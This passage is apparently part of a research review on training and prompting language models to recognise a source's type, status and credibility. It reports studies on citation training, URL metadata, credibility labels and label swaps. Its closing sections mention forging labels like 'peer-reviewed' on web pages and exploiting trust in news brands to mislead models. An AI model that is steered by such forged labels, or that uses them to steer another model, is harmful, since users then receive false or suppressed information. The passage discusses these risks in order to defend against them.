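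One possible explanation is that the small adjustments training makes to a model's parameters when it learns a definition with the reliable tag also improve its answers to the matching questions. After the first stage, these adjustments aligned more closely with those for the matching questions and answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment, but they do not know what produces it.

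They also trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, which tag had accompanied an alias, but it could not do so with the standard word order. A model might therefore learn more from good sources and still be unable to tell a user what kind of source a fact came from.

Real documents are also labelled much less clearly. In the experiment, a tag came directly before every statement and always meant the same thing. In a real court order, the line that marks it as interim may be 20 pages away from the sentence a user needs, and an order that was in force during training may no longer be in force.

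### Training a model to cite what it learned

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to name the training document its answer came from. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each one an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", built from the surnames in it. They continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

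Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly. The researchers think the model linked the identifier to the whole document and not to the individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked better, and the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. The repetition made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less demanding method also gave reasonable results. In that method, the identifier appears only at the end of the document, and the model recites the rest of the document before giving it.

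Software could use a document's identifier to look up its type and status, which the identifier itself does not show. This might help catch retracted findings that a model repeats from training without a citation, since software could not otherwise check them against a retraction database. At the accuracy Khalifa and colleagues achieved, however, the software would check the wrong document more often than the right one.

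### Web addresses and other labels in training text

Most training text comes from the web, so developers already have one piece of information about its source, the web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that ordinary training treats a meme saying "Tim doesn't cook anymore" the same way as a biography of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. They put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns by predicting text. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

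A model of 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of text labelled with website names, averaged 56.7 on ten general tests. A model trained without the names needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so the model evidently benefited from information about which documents came from the same website. The saving in training text is therefore not evidence that the model learned which sites publish jokes or reliable facts.

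Another result suggests that the model learned something about what each site is like. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered 54.7% of the questions in a common-sense test correctly. Adding the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, raised this to 60.9%, while adding the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The address changed how the model wrote its own answers, but the researchers did not test whether the model would judge a claim from 4chan differently.

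Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later found a narrower benefit in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Adding full web addresses also reduced the amount of training text needed, but the gain appeared only when the test prompts contained five worked examples. They could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' two-phase method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests. They also tried labels for a document's topic and its format, which is the closer of the two to document type, but the labels did not speed up training.

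A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that more detailed labels could help. In the earlier study, software chose each document's topic and format from lists of 24 topics and 24 formats. In the follow-up, a language model described them in its own words. The researchers also tried putting the label after the document and training the new model to predict it. The table shows average scores on nine general tests. A model trained without labels averaged 46.7.

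| Label | Score with label before the document | Score with label after the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Educational quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational quality, fine scale | 47.3 | 46.8 |

The differences are small, and the tests cover general knowledge and reasoning. The second column is still more interesting for recognising document types, because a label at the end makes the model work out the topic and format from the text itself, while a label in front gives it the answer. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way would tell a user that an article is satire, but the method could be tried with labels such as "dissent" or "interim report".

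Training a model with labels can also make it worse at handling text without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial text generated by 32 sets of grammatical rules. Some models were trained with labels that identified the rules, and all were tested without labels.

After reading five symbols, a model trained without labels continued the text grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with partial labels and 0% for one trained with full labels. After 25 symbols, the rates were 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. The models trained with labels were apparently trained less on inferring the rules from a few symbols, because labels identified the rules in about half of their training examples.

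Retrieval systems similarly give a model a short passage without its heading. A model that had often seen "court opinion" or "satire" above its training texts might be worse at recognising an unlabelled fragment. The loss might be slight, though, because a passage of 500 characters contains far more clues than five symbols do. Leaving some of the training text unlabelled may not prevent the loss. Higuchi and colleagues left about half of the text unlabelled and still found it, while both studies of web addresses by Fan's group left 10% unlabelled.

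### Training on passages labelled by credibility

Other researchers have trained models to use credibility labels on the documents they receive with a question. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built about 15,000 training examples from existing collections of questions. They used a retrieval program to score how well each passage matched the question, then converted the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility. Given the passages, labels and correct answer, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The researchers then trained smaller models to produce such explanations.

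For the tests, they calculated credibility from three things: relevance (*R*), the document's age when the user asked the question (*T*) and the reliability of the source (*S*). Relevance and reliability each have three levels, which can be written as 3, 2 and 1:

credibility = the lower of *S* and max(*R* − ⌊*T* ÷ threshold⌋, 1)

The brackets around the division mean rounding down. If the threshold were 30 days, a highly relevant article from 45 days ago would drop from 3 to 2. If it came from a source rated 1, its final credibility would be 1.

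One test mixed real news with fake articles that language models had written to support wrong answers. Another mixed current news with outdated or irrelevant articles. The table compares the standard Mistral 7B model with a version trained on the labels.

| Model and input | Correct with fake news present | Correct with outdated news present |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mistral 7B, no labels | 20.4% | 59.8% |
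| Standard Mistral 7B, labels in the prompt | 31.5% | 67.9% |
| Trained Mistral 7B, labels in the prompt | 61.3% | 83.5% |

The questions in the fake-news test had four options, so the standard model without labels did worse than guessing. Labels helped somewhat, and training helped much more. Llama 2 70B, a larger model without the special training, fell from 43.0% to 27.9% on the fake-news test when it received labels. These models are old, and Gracia's test with EU laws suggests that current ones may need less training to use a label.

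The trained model learned to use a label rather than recognise a source. Pan and colleagues wrote or collected the articles themselves, so they could correctly label every fake article low and every real one high. With a single label, the model also cannot tell whether a low-rated article is old, off-topic or invented, so it cannot explain the rating to the user. The formula would also fail to flag a recent, relevant order that a higher court vacated the next day, because the order comes from a reliable source.

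Labelling documents by hand is expensive. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility automatically by assuming that credible documents tend to agree with one another. This should help when one bad page contradicts many good ones. It is less suited to cases where a source's status changes. For example, on the day a court overrules a precedent, nearly every document about that precedent will agree with the old rule.

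### Wrong labels and the effects of further training

Su and colleagues swapped high and low trust labels in fact-checking systems. They took most of the labels from ratings of whole websites, and one of their examples shows how such a label can mislead. The system was checking a false claim that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. According to evidence on Facebook, the church's senior pastor had referred to social distancing. With Facebook labelled low-trust, the system accepted the claim with 95% confidence. When the researchers changed the label to high-trust, it rejected the claim, also with 95% confidence. The same thing happened in all five training runs.

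The researchers also tested how reinforcement learning affects this dependence on labels. The model made eight attempts at each claim, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others. Attempts earned points for correct verdicts, the right format and citing evidence; trust labels were not part of the score. After training, swapping the labels changed 15.0% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts, up from 10.5%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

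The training data may have encouraged this, because every claim in it with a low-trust source was false. But switches between "supported" and "refuted" became rarer, and they should have become more common if the model had simply learned that "low" means "false". The whole increase in changed verdicts came from changes to or from "not enough information".

Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This lowered the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model still became less confident when the labels got worse, as the researchers intended. The method did not reduce reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

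This training would not suit a label such as "overruled", which should change the answer. A developer could adapt the method by showing the model a court order with and without notice that a higher court had vacated it, and rewarding a different answer for each version. The training would also need to include edits that should not affect the answer, such as a new typeface or a more famous court's name on an order of the same kind, so that the model did not learn to react to every alteration.

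Schuster and colleagues used a related method to reduce the effect of repetition, which had led models to side with a social media user over a government agency. They trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repeating a social media user's table from 33.2 to 7.2 percentage points. The training used only newspapers and individual people as sources, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. The material was simple tables about fictional subjects, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work on ordinary search results.

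### Instructions in the prompt

Instructing a model takes far fewer resources than training it, but the measured effects are mixed. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to be influenced by "simple repetition". This strengthened the models' original preferences between sources, but repetition could still overturn those preferences in most cases.

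Su and colleagues tried a prompt that directly stated their rule that labels should not decide the verdict. With this prompt, swapping the labels changed more verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Most of the additional changes were to or from "not enough information", and the prompt also advised the model to ask for more searching when it had only low-trust evidence. The models may have been following that advice, so the result is better evidence about prompts with two competing aims than about instructions in general.

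Models also differ in how they respond to a statement about a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models a wrong answer from a source and varied the source's stated accuracy. When that figure rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma went from following the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, and Claude went from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT's rate hardly changed, at 7.4% and 9.6%, and Qwen's stayed at about 27%. Gemma's response may be reasonable, because a source that is right 90% of the time deserves attention. But the same instruction could have a large effect on one model and none on another, and a false statement about a source would most mislead the model that responds most to such statements.

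None of these prompts made a model state the type of document before using it. A developer might write: "First state the type of document, the stage of the case and whether the document still stands. Write 'unknown' if the text does not show this. Then summarise it."

This prompt may help. The systems Tay tested often noticed a retraction stamp only when asked about it, and with this prompt a model would be asked every time. The model would also have its own description of the document in its context as it wrote the summary. In the tests where models recognised a weak source but relied on it anyway, researchers had usually asked about the source separately.

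The instruction could also do harm, because a model that has to report a source's status may guess, and so raise a false alarm where it would otherwise have said nothing. Letting the model write "unknown" should reduce that risk, but it cannot supply a missing retraction notice. In Lai's experiment with entertainment news, an instruction that helped DeepSeek made GPT-5.2 slightly worse, though the trial was small. Researchers could test the instruction fairly by running the paired documents described in the previous section with and without it, and counting both misses and false alarms.

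### Prestige, forged labels and lesser-known sources

A serious objection to all of these methods is that a model that learns to rely on labels or respected names may become easier to fool and may dismiss good work by unknown authors. The evidence supports both concerns. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag outweighed contrary evidence when it was 95% reliable. They warn that false beliefs that many documents repeat consistently, such as conspiracy theories, could come to look reliable in the same way. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that people could exploit a model's trust in news brands to make false content look credible or to suppress true content.

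The ratings behind the labels are also open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* and Su and colleagues both used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution on matters such as racism or sexism. A model trained to rank government agencies above individuals would get those cases wrong.

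Avoiding such training would not make a model neutral. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested already favoured popular sources, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Developers still have to decide what to do about preferences that ordinary training produces.

The objection is much stronger against ratings of reputation than against labels for type and status. Anyone can check a "retracted" label against the journal's notice, and the label applies equally to papers in *Nature Communications* and in obscure journals, so it counteracts prestige. Type labels are less safe, because a model could learn to discount every preprint or blog, including those by the leading expert on a subject. The label should change how the model describes a claim's origin to the user, but the evidence should still determine how far the model accepts the claim.

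Better training data could help models separate a source's status from its prestige. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of real and fake news, examines classifiers that can use the publisher as a shortcut to the right answer. Their performance fell to near chance on a different collection. The audit proposes training data in which true and false articles come from the same publisher, for example by including an outlet's retracted or corrected articles. For scientific papers, this would mean pairing retracted and sound papers from the same journal, on similar subjects and by equally well-known researchers, so that a model could not succeed by recognising the journal's name.

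If a model accepts any text that looks like a label, a website owner can forge one by writing "peer-reviewed" or "final judgment" at the top of a page. It would be safer for software to take the label from a court docket or a journal's records and put it in a part of the prompt that retrieved pages cannot alter. Errors in those records would still reach the model, so the answer should also cite the record and give the date when the software last checked it.
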